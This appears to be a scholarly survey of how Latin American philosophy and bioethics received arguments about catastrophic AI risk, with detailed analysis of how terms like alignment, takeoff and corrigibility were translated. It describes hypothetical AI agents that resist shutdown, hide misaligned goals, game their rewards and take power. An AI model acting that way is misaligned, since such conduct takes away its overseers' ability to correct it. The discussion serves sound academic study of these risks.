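# How AI catastrophic risk arguments were received in Latin American philosophy and bioethics

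## The risk argument and the scholars who received it

Since the 2010s, philosophers and bioethicists in Latin America have written about the argument that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and end humanity or ruin its future. The argument reached them mostly in English. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed its best-known form at Oxford, in a 2012 paper and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has defended a version of it in a book, and in 2023 two AI pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, voiced similar concerns. Some Latin American scholars adopted the argument unchanged, others modified or rejected it, and much of the profession did not discuss it.

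Two terms from the English-language debate, effective altruism and longtermism, come up repeatedly. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism is the view, shared by many of them, that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

### The argument in five steps

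Versions differ, but most of them have this shape:

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
2. High intelligence does not bring good values with it (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals give a capable agent reasons to gain power and to avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence).
4. Giving a machine the goals that people want it to have is hard, and people may have to succeed the first time (the alignment problem).
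5. So a catastrophe in which people lose control of such machines is a serious possibility.

The first premise is a forecast, usually about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding and refers to a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, rather than one built for a single task. Both definitions concern performance, so neither requires the machine to be conscious.

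For the second premise, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A Kantian may reply that a fully rational being would grasp the moral law and act on it. Bostrom can grant this, but he answers that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever further faculty moral insight requires. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it gives no reason to expect bad goals. That reason has to come from the fourth premise.

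The reasoning behind the third premise starts with an agent whose goal lies some way in the future. The agent can work toward that goal next year only if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goals, since a rewritten agent would no longer work for the present ones. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue the same few means.

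Much of the current dispute is about that "probably." Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The risk argument depends on a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds no argument, informal or mathematical, that establishes this claim. His objection leaves Bostrom's reasoning about means intact, but it shows that the third premise cannot support the risk argument alone. How far an agent would go for power depends on what else it values, and therefore on how badly its makers got its goals wrong.

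Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. Designers usually reward a system for some measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can earn the reward without doing what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. A system can also learn the wrong goal from good training. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. Such mistakes are harmless while people can see them and try again. The worry about the first attempt comes from combining this premise with the third. A machine with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them and resist correction, and if it were also powerful enough to succeed, people would not get a second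 try.

Thorstad doubts that errors of this kind would grow to the required size. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but it would not be dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so highly that it outweighed every other concern. He also points out that the standard examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence against dangerous misalignment, because it shows that a model can describe what people value, but not that it would act on those values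 when carrying out a task. The orthogonality thesis was meant to distinguish between the two.

The move from the premises to the conclusion also hides some steps. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), set them out. In Thorstad's restatement, Carlsmith's six claims are that by 2070:

- people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost;
- they will have strong incentives to do so;
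- aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
- some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power;
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of the six claims conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. If each had a probability of 80 percent, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26 percent. A critic can lower the total by casting doubt on any one claim, but has to bring the probability of at least one claim close to zero to dispel the worry. Carlsmith is concerned about systems outside human control imposing a loss of power on people, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

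### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called a risk existential if it could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of "desirable future development". His 2002 definition, which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page reproduces, lacks the word "premature". The word matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

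Extinction is only one of four kinds of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's scheme. Humanity might instead survive but stagnate permanently, well short of the technology it could have developed. It might reach that technology but end up in a dismal state that can't be repaired, or reach it in a good state and later lose everything. If billions of people lived on under the permanent rule of machines with worthless goals, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. An objection to forecasts of human extinction can therefore leave much of the worry unanswered.

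Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. If people changed themselves so much that biologists would class them as another species, he would not see that as a catastrophe in itself, and he suggests that permanently preventing such a change might be one. His definition of risk is therefore compatible with the hopes of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond present human biological limits. A reader who dislikes those hopes has some reason to be wary of the definition, but the five steps above do not depend on transhumanist hopes.

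Catastrophic risk is a wider class that also includes very large disasters from which humanity could recover. To show why the difference might matter, Bostrom borrows the British philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the larger gap between the first two, but Parfit saw it between the last two, because only the third outcome destroys all the generations that could have followed. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

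For this sum, Bostrom explicitly assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if present choices decide whether it occurs at all. Many philosophers reject one or the other assumption but can still take the risk argument seriously, since a takeover by machines could kill or subjugate people who are already alive. Longtermism affects how much priority the risk deserves but not whether the risk is real.

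### The departments and the clinics

Most of the philosophers who encountered the argument had been trained in other traditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Latin American Philosophy*, Martin Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre dominated philosophy in the region between 1940 and 1960. Both worked in phenomenology, which starts from lived experience. Marxism, analytic philosophy and the history of philosophy became more influential after 1960. So did the philosophy of liberation, which began in Argentina in the early 1970s and drew on the theory that poor countries stay poor because they depend on rich ones. The encyclopedia also describes Latin American philosophers as more concerned with social questions than their colleagues in the United States.

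Fanton, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Pesquisa filosófica no Brasil*, searched Brazil's federal catalogue of theses under the field "Filosofia". After removing incomplete and unsuitable entries, they had 11,726 master's and doctoral theses from 1991 to 2021. They used software to sort the abstracts into topics by the words that tend to occur together. Phenomenology and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, made up 12.7 percent of the material. Heidegger was the largest single topic, at 3 percent. Critical theory, the German tradition of social criticism from Theodor Adorno to Axel Honneth, made up 6 percent.

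None of the 74 topics is the philosophy of technology or artificial intelligence. The closest is a topic on mental representation, which has a share of 0.75 percent and includes "machines" among its five most common words. Brazilian students could still encounter a critical philosophy of technology through particular authors. Heidegger and the Frankfurt philosopher Herbert Marcuse wrote about technology, and each has his own topic. Hans Jonas, who argued for a duty of caution towards future generations, is prominent in a topic on moral responsibility.

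Studying philosophy through authors is the norm. Only 17 of the 74 topics lack a philosopher's name among their most probable words, a far smaller share than similar studies found in English-language journals. Fanton and colleagues trace the habit to the University of São Paulo, where visiting French scholars taught students to reconstruct the inner logic of a canonical work. Bostrom's argument was not tied to a canonical author, which may help explain why some readers connected it to one. When Corrêa and de Oliveira (2020) took up the argument in the Porto Alegre journal *Veritas*, they approached it through David Hume and phenomenology. De Oliveira had earlier written the chapter on phenomenology in Nuccetelli's *A Companion to Latin American Philosophy* (2010).

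Analytic philosophers, whose approach is closest to Bostrom's, were a smaller but not negligible group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Philosophy in Latin America* dates established communities in Argentina, Mexico and Brazil to the early 1990s, and Colombia's has grown quickly since. The region had philosophers who could follow a technical argument about artificial agents, and some of their best-known work is close to the foundations of AI. The Argentine Carlos Alchourrón helped create the standard formal theory of how a reasoner should revise its beliefs, and the Brazilian Newton da Costa built logics in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

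Much of Latin American bioethics developed in medicine, public health and law, so the 0.9 percent of Brazilian philosophy theses that fall under it are a poor guide to its size or character. The words that mark the topic in those theses include "Singer", "Mill" and "animals", which point to debates in English-language utilitarianism, a tradition that a prominent part of the region's bioethics opposes. In 2003, Volnei Garrafa and Dora Porto, in Brasília, proposed an "intervention bioethics" that puts poverty, exclusion and public health first. Someone with those priorities will ask what a possible disaster decades away has to do with patients who cannot get treatment today. Others in the field have taken an interest in catastrophic risk, including Murilo Vilaça, who has written on human extinction.

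### Adopting, reworking, refusing, ignoring

These scholars responded to the argument in four ways. Some adopted it, accepting its premises largely unchanged and working on the problem. Corrêa and de Oliveira, for example, quoted Bostrom's two theses in Portuguese and looked for a better way to teach machines human values.

In Argentina, Andrade (2023) reworks the risk argument in *Problemas filosóficos de la inteligencia artificial general*, keeping the alarm but basing it on machine consciousness. Andrade argues that the more capable a system is of becoming conscious, the greater the existential risk, because a strange new subject may want to direct its own evolution. Bostrom's version doesn't require machines to be conscious, so a proof that they never can be would damage Andrade's argument but not Bostrom's.

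A scholar can refuse the risk argument in two ways. One is to deny a premise, as the Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis in effect does when he argues that no digital computer could reproduce a human brain. His claim may not refute the first premise, however, which requires a machine to outperform people but not to copy them. The other way is to object to the attention the argument gets, without disputing its premises, on the ground that AI already harms people who have little power to resist. This objection is about priorities, so it could be correct even if all five steps were sound, and it gives no reason to doubt them.

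Neglect is harder to document than any other response. Andrade complained in 2023 that Spanish-language scholarship had not given AGI enough attention. The Brazilian thesis topics are consistent with that complaint, but they cover only one country and end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A few theses on AI risk could also be hidden within a larger topic. Nobody appears to have published a systematic survey of the subject, such as a count of articles in SciELO or Redalyc, the two big open-access indexes of Latin American journals.

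The literature also has loose boundaries. It includes scholars who work in the region or publish in its journals, some of whom write in English. Andrade's article was published in Seville, and authors from Spain are included where Latin Americans read or publish them. Close reading of these works can establish what a scholar argued and whether the argument holds, but not how many colleagues agreed.

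## How the key terms were translated into Spanish and Portuguese

Readers who knew English could study the risk argument in the original. Others depended on translated books, newspaper articles and websites, which appeared in Spanish and Portuguese at different times and were written by people who did not share a vocabulary. Most terms kept their meaning. When a term lost its meaning, it was usually because of a translator's choice or a writer's haste, since both languages could generally express what the English did. The exception is "safety" and "security", for which Spanish has only "seguridad" and Portuguese only "segurança".

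### The translated books

A newspaper profile of Bostrom appeared in Portuguese before his book *Superintelligence* did. The Spanish daily *El País* published the profile, by Elola (2016), on 14 February 2016. Two days later the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, a Jesuit institute in southern Brazil, republished it in Portuguese, with a note in brackets that the book had not yet come out there. The article vividly describes a takeover in which machines pretend to be docile and then attack with hacked drones and mosquito-sized robots, but it explains the concepts less well. It uses "riscos existenciais" without a definition, and Bostrom appears to say that he is building up research on "controle do problema", control of the problem. He almost certainly meant the control problem, his name for the question of how people could control what a superintelligence does. The Brazilian edition of his book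 later used the correct word order, "o problema do controle".

The Spanish edition of Bostrom's *Superinteligencia* came first, published by Teell as a paperback in October 2016. It also reached university libraries in Central America, whose shared catalogue lists a third edition with 331 pages. The cataloguers dated it 2014 and put the publisher in Oxford. Both details seem to come from the English original, and anyone who relied on the date would think that Spanish readers had the book two years earlier than they did.

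Brazilian readers did not have a translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* until 2018, when DarkSide Books in Rio de Janeiro published one. It adds "para um novo mundo" ("for a new world") to the English subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". The addition makes the strategies sound like preparations for a promising future, when Bostrom's concern is whether people would survive the transition. The essayist Alexandre Quaresma reviewed the translation within months, in *A superinteligência de Bostrom* (2018), and quoted it at such length that the review is also a good record of its wording.

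Later books were translated less formally. *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, has an unofficial Spanish version. A volunteer announced it on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, in a post titled *Spanish Translation of "The Precipice" by Toby Ord (Unofficial)*. A list of posts on the forum dates it to about 2023. A reader has since asked for a copy because the download link no longer worked.

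In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. An early press sheet from Destino, a commercial publisher in Spain, scheduled the Spanish edition, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026), for March 2026. A later sheet moved it to April and added endorsements, including one from Jaime Sevilla, director of the research centre Epoch AI. Sevilla thinks the pair are wrong to predict extinction but right about the challenge of advanced systems with goals of their own. There appears to be no Brazilian edition yet, but a São Paulo bookshop sells the English edition as an import.

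The largest body of translated work is online and in Spanish. Stafforini, an Argentine who lives in Buenos Aires, directs Tlön, an organisation that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. In March 2025 his team launched the website Altruismo Eficaz. By then the team had translated more than 650,000 words, according to *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* (2025), including the movement's introductory handbook, dozens of well-known articles and hundreds of short encyclopedia entries. Tags on every article link to these entries, since some of the ideas may have no other introduction in Spanish. In the site's audio versions, Martin Wullich, a popular Argentine voice actor, reads Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", and synthetic voices read most of the others. The team planned similar sites in Arabic, French, Italian, Korean and Japanese, but did not mention Portuguese.

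Some effective altruists have begun writing in Spanish themselves. The forum post *¿Por qué escribir en español?* discusses why they should, and treats the language as something the region's effective altruists share. Melchor (2025) announced his own book in *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"*, but it is about global health, poverty and giving. Most of the vocabulary of AI risk still comes from translators.

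### The terms side by side

| English term | Spanish or Portuguese | What the English distinguishes | Does the translation keep it? | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security | "seguridad"; "segurança" | Preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, as against protection from attackers | Only with an added word or a clear context | AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity |
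| Alignment | "alineación", "alineamiento"; "alinhamento" | Making a system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value, as against making it more capable | Yes | The two Spanish words name two different problems |
| Existential risk | "riesgo existencial"; "risco existencial" | Extinction or permanent loss of potential, as against a disaster that allows recovery | Yes, if the writer defines it | A crisis of meaning, or extinction alone |
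| Longtermism | "largoplacismo" | A moral view about the very long run, as against ordinary planning ahead | Mostly | The opposite of short-sighted politics |
| Takeoff | "partida", "tomada" | The rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, as against a takeover | Partly with "partida"; not with "tomada" | The moment when machines overtake people, or seize power |
| Seed AI | "IA embrionária" | An AI that can improve its own design, as against one that only learns | Yes, in the definition | A primitive early stage of AI |
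| Corrigibility | "corrigibilidade" | An agent that does not resist correction, as against one with an off switch | Yes, but explanations vary | Any machine that people can turn off |

### One word for safety and security

Spanish "seguridad" and Portuguese "segurança" can each mean either "safety" or "security". An AI system that pursues the wrong goal and causes an accident has a safety failure, even if nobody attacked it, whereas the theft of a copy is a security failure, even if the system works exactly as its makers intended. The two failures can be connected, since a thief may misuse the stolen copy, but they require different experts and remedies. Both words also cover policing and national defence, and the Spanish term "seguridad social" includes pensions.

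Spanish can mark the narrower sense of "seguridad" with an adjective. In his endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Hugo Viciana writes "seguridad informática" for the computer security ideas they draw on, while Destino's publicity for the book uses plain "seguridad" for the human safety that good policies would protect. The wider sense has no equally familiar label in AI, so writers rely on context or a paraphrase. An introduction on Altruismo Eficaz describes technical safety research as the search for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously, which is longer than the English term but distinguishes it from defence against hackers.

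In Portuguese, context often shows whether "segurança" means safety or security. In a section on "problemas de segurança em IA", Corrêa and de Oliveira cite a well-known 2016 paper by its English title, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The problems they list are harmful side effects, agents that earn their reward in unintended ways, and agents that resist interruption. None of these requires an attacker, so "segurança" here means safety. Bostrom's Brazilian translator also uses the word, clearly in the same sense, where Bostrom complains that most AI pioneers said nothing about the dangers of their work. The related adjective "seguro" can also mean certain, as when Corrêa and de Oliveira later write about philosophers who wanted "absolutamente seguro" knowledge of the external world.

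The difficulty becomes more serious when a writer moves from Portuguese into English and must choose between "safety" and "security". In *A decolonial critical theory of artificial intelligence*, written in English, de Oliveira (2024) calls a Brazilian group the "Network for Ethical and Safe AI, RAIES", where the final "S" presumably stands for "segura". In the same sentence, he says the group provides "AI Ethics and Security guidelines" to make the interaction between people and AI "safe and beneficial to all". The network's name and the guidelines' stated purpose both indicate that he means safety, so "Security" is evidently a literal translation of "segurança".

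An English-speaking reader could easily miss this, because protection against attackers would be a natural concern in all the uses of AI that de Oliveira discusses around that sentence. Just before it, he lists Brazilian uses that include facial recognition and fraud prevention at banks, and he goes on to smart cities, where sensors and public services share data over the internet. He also writes that only a minority of major advanced AI projects do research in "ethics and security areas". Taken literally, this means that most of them neglect their defences against intruders. If he meant safety, as seems likely, he is complaining that they neglect how their own systems behave, which is much closer to Bostrom's complaint. Portuguese explains how the mistake came about, but English offered de Oliveira both words, and he had used the right one a few words earlier. The meaning was therefore lost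 through careless use of English, whereas the Portuguese phrase "ética e segurança" is itself ambiguous, and a writer can make it clear only by adding something.

### Alignment, existential risk and longtermism

The Portuguese "alinhamento" and the Spanish "alineación" and "alineamiento" are close counterparts of "alignment" and are hard to misread. A search for one Spanish form will miss works that use only the other. Some definitions are a bigger problem than the words. In its note on Yudkowsky, Destino describes the alignment field as the effort to understand how intelligences beyond the human level think, behave and pursue their objectives, which omits the aim of making those objectives fit what people want.

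Corrêa and de Oliveira use "alinhamento de valores", a literal translation of "value alignment". In both Portuguese and English, the phrase can suggest that only moral values are at issue. The technical problem is broader and can arise even with a goal as mundane as keeping tomatoes watered.

The word "existential" in "existential risk" is again the same in all three languages, but Latin American philosophers were used to associating it with existentialism, which had a large place in the region's philosophy departments. Corrêa and de Oliveira call Heidegger's philosophy "hermenêutico-existencialista" in the same article where they present Bostrom's two theses. A philosopher with that background might at first take a "risco existencial" to be a threat to the meaning of a person's life. Elola's profile makes this misreading easier because it leaves the term undefined and then turns to automation,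 with Bostrom talking about people who need their jobs to feel that their lives have meaning. But the profile opens with threats to the survival of the species, which is enough to correct an attentive reader.

The word "existential" is also ambiguous in English, where people speak of existential crises, so translation did not create the problem. A short definition removes the ambiguity and prevents the more common mistake of equating existential risk with extinction. Bostrom (2009) covers both extinction and the lasting loss of potential in one sentence.

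"Largoplacismo", the Spanish word for longtermism, comes from "largo plazo", the long term. Martínez Suárez (2023), in *La responsabilidad de tener el futuro de la humanidad en nuestras manos*, introduces the view under its English name, with the Spanish word in brackets, and dates the term to 2017, when Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill first used it. The ending "-ismo" correctly signals a doctrine. But Spanish already had "cortoplacismo", a common criticism of politicians who look no further than the next election, and "largoplacismo" sounds like a word for planning ahead. Most people favour planning ahead but far fewer are longtermists, so a reader who notices only the contrast with "cortoplacismo" may endorse longtermism without realising it.

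Word order can add another ambiguity. An audio article on Altruismo Eficaz discusses "gobernanza de la IA largoplacista". The phrase should mean work on AI governance by people with longtermist aims, but because the adjective follows "IA", it can equally mean the governance of a longtermist AI. Reordering the words as "gobernanza largoplacista de la IA" would have avoided the ambiguity.

### Takeoff, seed AI and corrigibility

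Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and much of his argument depends on how long it takes. The Brazilian translator chose "partida", which can mean a departure, the starting of an engine or a match between two players. "Decolagem", the ordinary word for an aircraft's takeoff, would have kept the image of a steep climb. In one passage that Quaresma quotes, a "partida rápida" lasts minutes, hours or days, and nobody notices anything until the game ("o jogo") is lost, so a reader could take the phrase to mean a quick match.

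Quaresma explains "partida" as the moment when machine intelligence would catch up with people or overtake them. In the passage he quotes, the term refers to an interval, most of which comes after that moment. He sees why speed matters, and warns that people could do little to keep order if the pace were very fast. But his explanation makes the term harder to use, because it makes little sense to ask whether a moment is slow or fast.

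Corrêa and de Oliveira, writing two years after the Brazilian edition, did not adopt its term. They translate "fast takeoff" as "tomadas rápidas" and describe it as a drastic seizure of power by artificial systems. In a "slow takeoff", they write, people gradually become dependent on AI and come partly under its control. Both descriptions fit a takeover, which is a change in who holds power, better than a takeoff, which is a change in what machines can do. The Brazilian edition of Bostrom includes an example of a takeoff without a takeover, in which cheap digital minds flood the labour market over several years and dismissed workers demand a basic income from governments that are still in charge.

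The confusion matters because, if a takeoff is a seizure of power by definition, anyone who accepts the forecast in the first premise has also accepted the catastrophe in the conclusion, which makes the premises about goals and power redundant. Corrêa and de Oliveira do not argue this way, since they go on to discuss both goals and power. They also print the English terms in brackets, so readers who know the debate can notice the error.

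"Seed AI", Bostrom's term for a system able to improve its own design, became "IA embrionária". The book compares it with the "máquina criança", Alan Turing's proposal for a machine that would learn as a child does. Turing's machine adds knowledge to a more or less fixed architecture, whereas the seed AI, which Bostrom calls more sophisticated, can redesign itself. The translation puts the stages in the wrong order, since an embryo comes before a child, but the definition next to it is accurate.

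"Corrigibilidade" does not have this problem, as it shares a Latin root with the English word. A corrigible agent lets people stop it, repair it and change its goals. Corrêa and de Oliveira introduce the property as another name for safe interruption, in a list of errors that programmers make when they specify a goal. It is an odd item for that list, since designers want corrigibility. Interruption is also only part of it, and someone who read only this passage might think that an off switch was enough. Later in the article, they explain that people must also be able to adjust the agent's rewards or its ranking of values, without the agent influencing or blocking the change. They add that nobody had yet found a way to guarantee this.

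Corrêa and de Oliveira leave several other terms in English, among them "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, and "human-in-the-loop", for a system whose rewards depend partly on a person. They use the English abbreviation "AGI" in one place and the Portuguese "IAG" in another. In Spanish, some writers now also use "IAG" for "inteligencia artificial generativa", the kind of AI that produces text and images, so a headline about the dangers of "IAG" could refer to either artificial general intelligence or generative AI.

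An essay in the Spanish magazine Telos uses the field's English name, "Population Ethics", before switching to "ética de la población". The English is helpful here because the Spanish phrase alone might suggest the morals of the general public.

Even writers who translate the terms have not settled on common ones. Recursive self-improvement, the process in which each version of a system designs a better one, is "automelhoria recursiva" in the Brazilian translation of Bostrom and "autoaperfeiçoamento recursivo" in Corrêa and de Oliveira. Both are accurate, but a student who learned the idea from one text might not recognise it in the other.

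### "Potencial axiológico"

The Brazilian edition defines an existential catastrophe in a passage on AI systems that malfunction. Bostrom argues that if a system too powerful for anyone to oppose malfunctions, the result could easily be "uma destruição global e definitiva do potencial axiológico da humanidade" (a global and final destruction of humanity's axiological potential), which he rephrases as a future practically empty of anything we could value.

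Axiology is the study of what is valuable, so humanity's "axiological potential" is all the good that its future could contain. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a future full of people or machines in which nothing worthwhile happened. The phrase appears again four pages later, in a scenario where an agent turns much of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and so prevents people from realising the potential. The adjective probably comes from Bostrom's English, which appears to use it too. The phrase is more demanding than the 2009 wording, which names extinction separately and uses only the word "potential".

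Bostrom's catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's axiological potential, concerns how much good the future will contain, but a Portuguese-speaking philosopher may well connect "axiológico" with the values that people hold. De Oliveira uses the English word this way when he calls for an "axiological" inquiry that would take human moral values seriously. Quaresma does the same later in his review, where he suggests that granting rights to machines would widen our horizons "em termos axiológicos" and might lead to a new axiology shared by humans and machines. On that reading, the catastrophe would be a moral decline in which people lose their values or their capacity to form any, and a critic of consumer society might conclude that it had already begun. For Bostrom, moral decline would count only if it permanently ruined the future.

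Quaresma asks his readers to notice the phrase but does not explain it. He then discusses how suddenly a superintelligence might appear, and says that such a case would be "o fim da linha para nós", the end of the line for us. Most of his other examples also involve people being subjugated or exterminated. These are existential catastrophes too, so he has not misread Bostrom, but he largely leaves out the possibility of a populated and worthless future.

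The explanatory clause in the Portuguese text, "qualquer coisa que pudéssemos valorizar" (anything that we could value), sets too low a standard, because people can value almost anything. Bostrom's 2013 definition sets a higher one by referring to "desirable" development. One of his four kinds of catastrophe is a dismal condition that nobody can repair, in which people might still value their friends and their meals. A strict reading of the Portuguese clause would exclude that case. A translator could have included it by writing "que tivéssemos razão para valorizar" (that we had reason to value).

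## Superintelligence, transhumanism and the limits of machines

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

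Quaresma quotes this passage, picks out the proviso and writes that control is the central question. Duarte Arias also quotes the passage in *Inteligencia artificial, superinteligencia y mejora cognitiva* (2026), and sees it as a starting point for techno-optimists. He presents superintelligence as a transhumanist project, and then argues that AI cannot deliver it. Other writers in the region have made one or both of these claims.

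### How technologies escape their makers

Quaresma accepts Bostrom's warning and does not discuss transhumanism. His review opens with Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and he sees no good reason to rule out the disaster. He adds an explanation, taken from three European thinkers, of how people lose control of what they make.

He quotes Hans Jonas's remark that human culture is a vulnerable artefact that can exhaust itself or go astray. He takes this to mean that a technical object escapes its makers' control once it becomes part of everyday events. The French sociologist Edgar Morin calls something similar the "ecology of action". Whatever people do enters a web of other actions and reactions, so it may fail or turn into something they never intended. Bruno Latour, who studied scientists and engineers at work, observed that technologies seem to move,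 and even to exist, without people.

Quaresma stretches Jonas's remark, which is about culture in general. The idea is sensible and fits cars and social networks well, but a car does not resist when a government changes the traffic laws. A superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes would have a goal, and therefore a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Morin's ecology of action can explain why a well-meant AI system would have unexpected effects, but not why people would be unable to correct them. Quaresma quotes Bostrom's explanation, which is that a hostile superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or altering its preferences. But he does not say how this differs from the ordinary difficulty of controlling technology, so his readers could conclude that ordinary caution would be enough.

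One of Quaresma's own examples is much closer to Bostrom. If people gave a superintelligence the final goal of ending environmental destruction, it might calculate that the most efficient method is to exterminate the species responsible. It could do this without hating anyone or feeling anything. Quaresma loses sight of this elsewhere, when he writes that anything could happen once AI systems are complex enough for people to call them "alive" and conscious. His last pages ask whether life can arise in inorganic matter, but the danger in his example doesn't depend on the answer.

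He also speculates that a superintelligence would treat the planet better than people do. It could run on sunlight and a few chemical elements, would not need oxygen, and might spread through the cosmos as the successor to biological intelligence. This is close to a transhumanist hope, though he does not name it as one.

### Posthumans as the danger

In Colombia, Rico Moreno (2024), in *El transhumanismo como el último riesgo catastrófico existencial*, argues that transhumanism is itself an existential risk, and one that theorists have overlooked. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

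1. Transhumanists want to use technology to make people superintelligent.
2. Human rights rest on dignity, and dignity rests on reason, which places people above animals and on a level with one another.
3. A superintelligent posthuman would reason so much better than *Homo sapiens* that the two would no longer be equals.
4. Posthumans might therefore treat ordinary people as an inferior race, and enslave or exterminate them.

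He compares the outcome to Nazism and to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Yet he considers transhumanism inevitable and does not want to stop it. He wants philosophers to rework the concept of dignity before posthumans arrive.

The second premise is doubtful even on Rico Moreno's own evidence. He cites legal scholars who read the Colombian constitution as making a person's dignity depend only on membership of the human species. On that view, a person of modest intelligence keeps full dignity however intelligent a posthuman may be. The problem would be the posthuman's unwillingness to respect that dignity, which a better definition would not change. Rico Moreno himself observes that a posthuman might regard human ethics as primitive and ignore it. He does not offer a new definition of dignity but asks how philosophers might write one.

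The claim that theorists overlooked the danger also needs qualifying. According to Duarte Arias, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists brain-computer interfaces and the biological enhancement of human brains among the possible routes to superintelligence. Rico Moreno complains that Vernor Vinge, the American writer who popularised the term "singularity", never specified where a dangerous superintelligence would come from, but Duarte Arias reports that Vinge named conscious computers, networks of people and computers, and the biological sciences as possible sources.

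Even so, Rico Moreno's scenario is awkward for Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to intelligent life that began on Earth rather than to *Homo sapiens*. If posthumans murdered everyone else and then built a long and flourishing civilisation, intelligent life would have survived and might go on to fulfil its potential, so the definition might not count the genocide as an existential catastrophe.

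Rico Moreno handles the argument about AI less well. Bostrom warns that artificial intellects need not have human motives. Rico Moreno quotes this statement, but takes it as a defence of such machines and replies that they might be hostile anyway. A machine without human motives might feel neither contempt nor pity, and it could destroy people simply because they were in its way. The posthumans Rico Moreno describes despise their inferiors, as human conquerors have done. Laws and rights are a natural response to that danger, but they would do little about a machine whose makers had given it the wrong goal. A misaligned AI would be just as dangerous if nobody could ever upload a mind to a computer and nobody wanted to become posthuman. Refuting transhumanism therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's warning, though anyone who treats the warning as a transhumanist promise may think it does.

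### Bostrom's transhumanism

Bostrom's critics have grounds for associating him with transhumanism. He co-founded Humanity+, the movement's international organisation, and helped draw up the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998, which Rico Moreno translates in full. Its eight points envisage overcoming ageing, involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth, and favour wide personal choice over memory aids, life extension and cryonics. They also warn that humanity could lose most or all of what it values through the misuse of new technologies, and call the reduction of existential risks an urgent priority.

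Transhumanism and catastrophic risk also appear together in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *La pregunta por la técnica en la era de la cibernética*, Maureira-Velásquez (2024) points to a passage where Bostrom imagines a galaxy of wonderful civilisations lasting billions of years, in which people might get to become "santos espíritus posthumanos" (holy posthuman spirits). Someone who finds that prospect repellent can fairly ask how much it affects what Bostrom counts as a loss.

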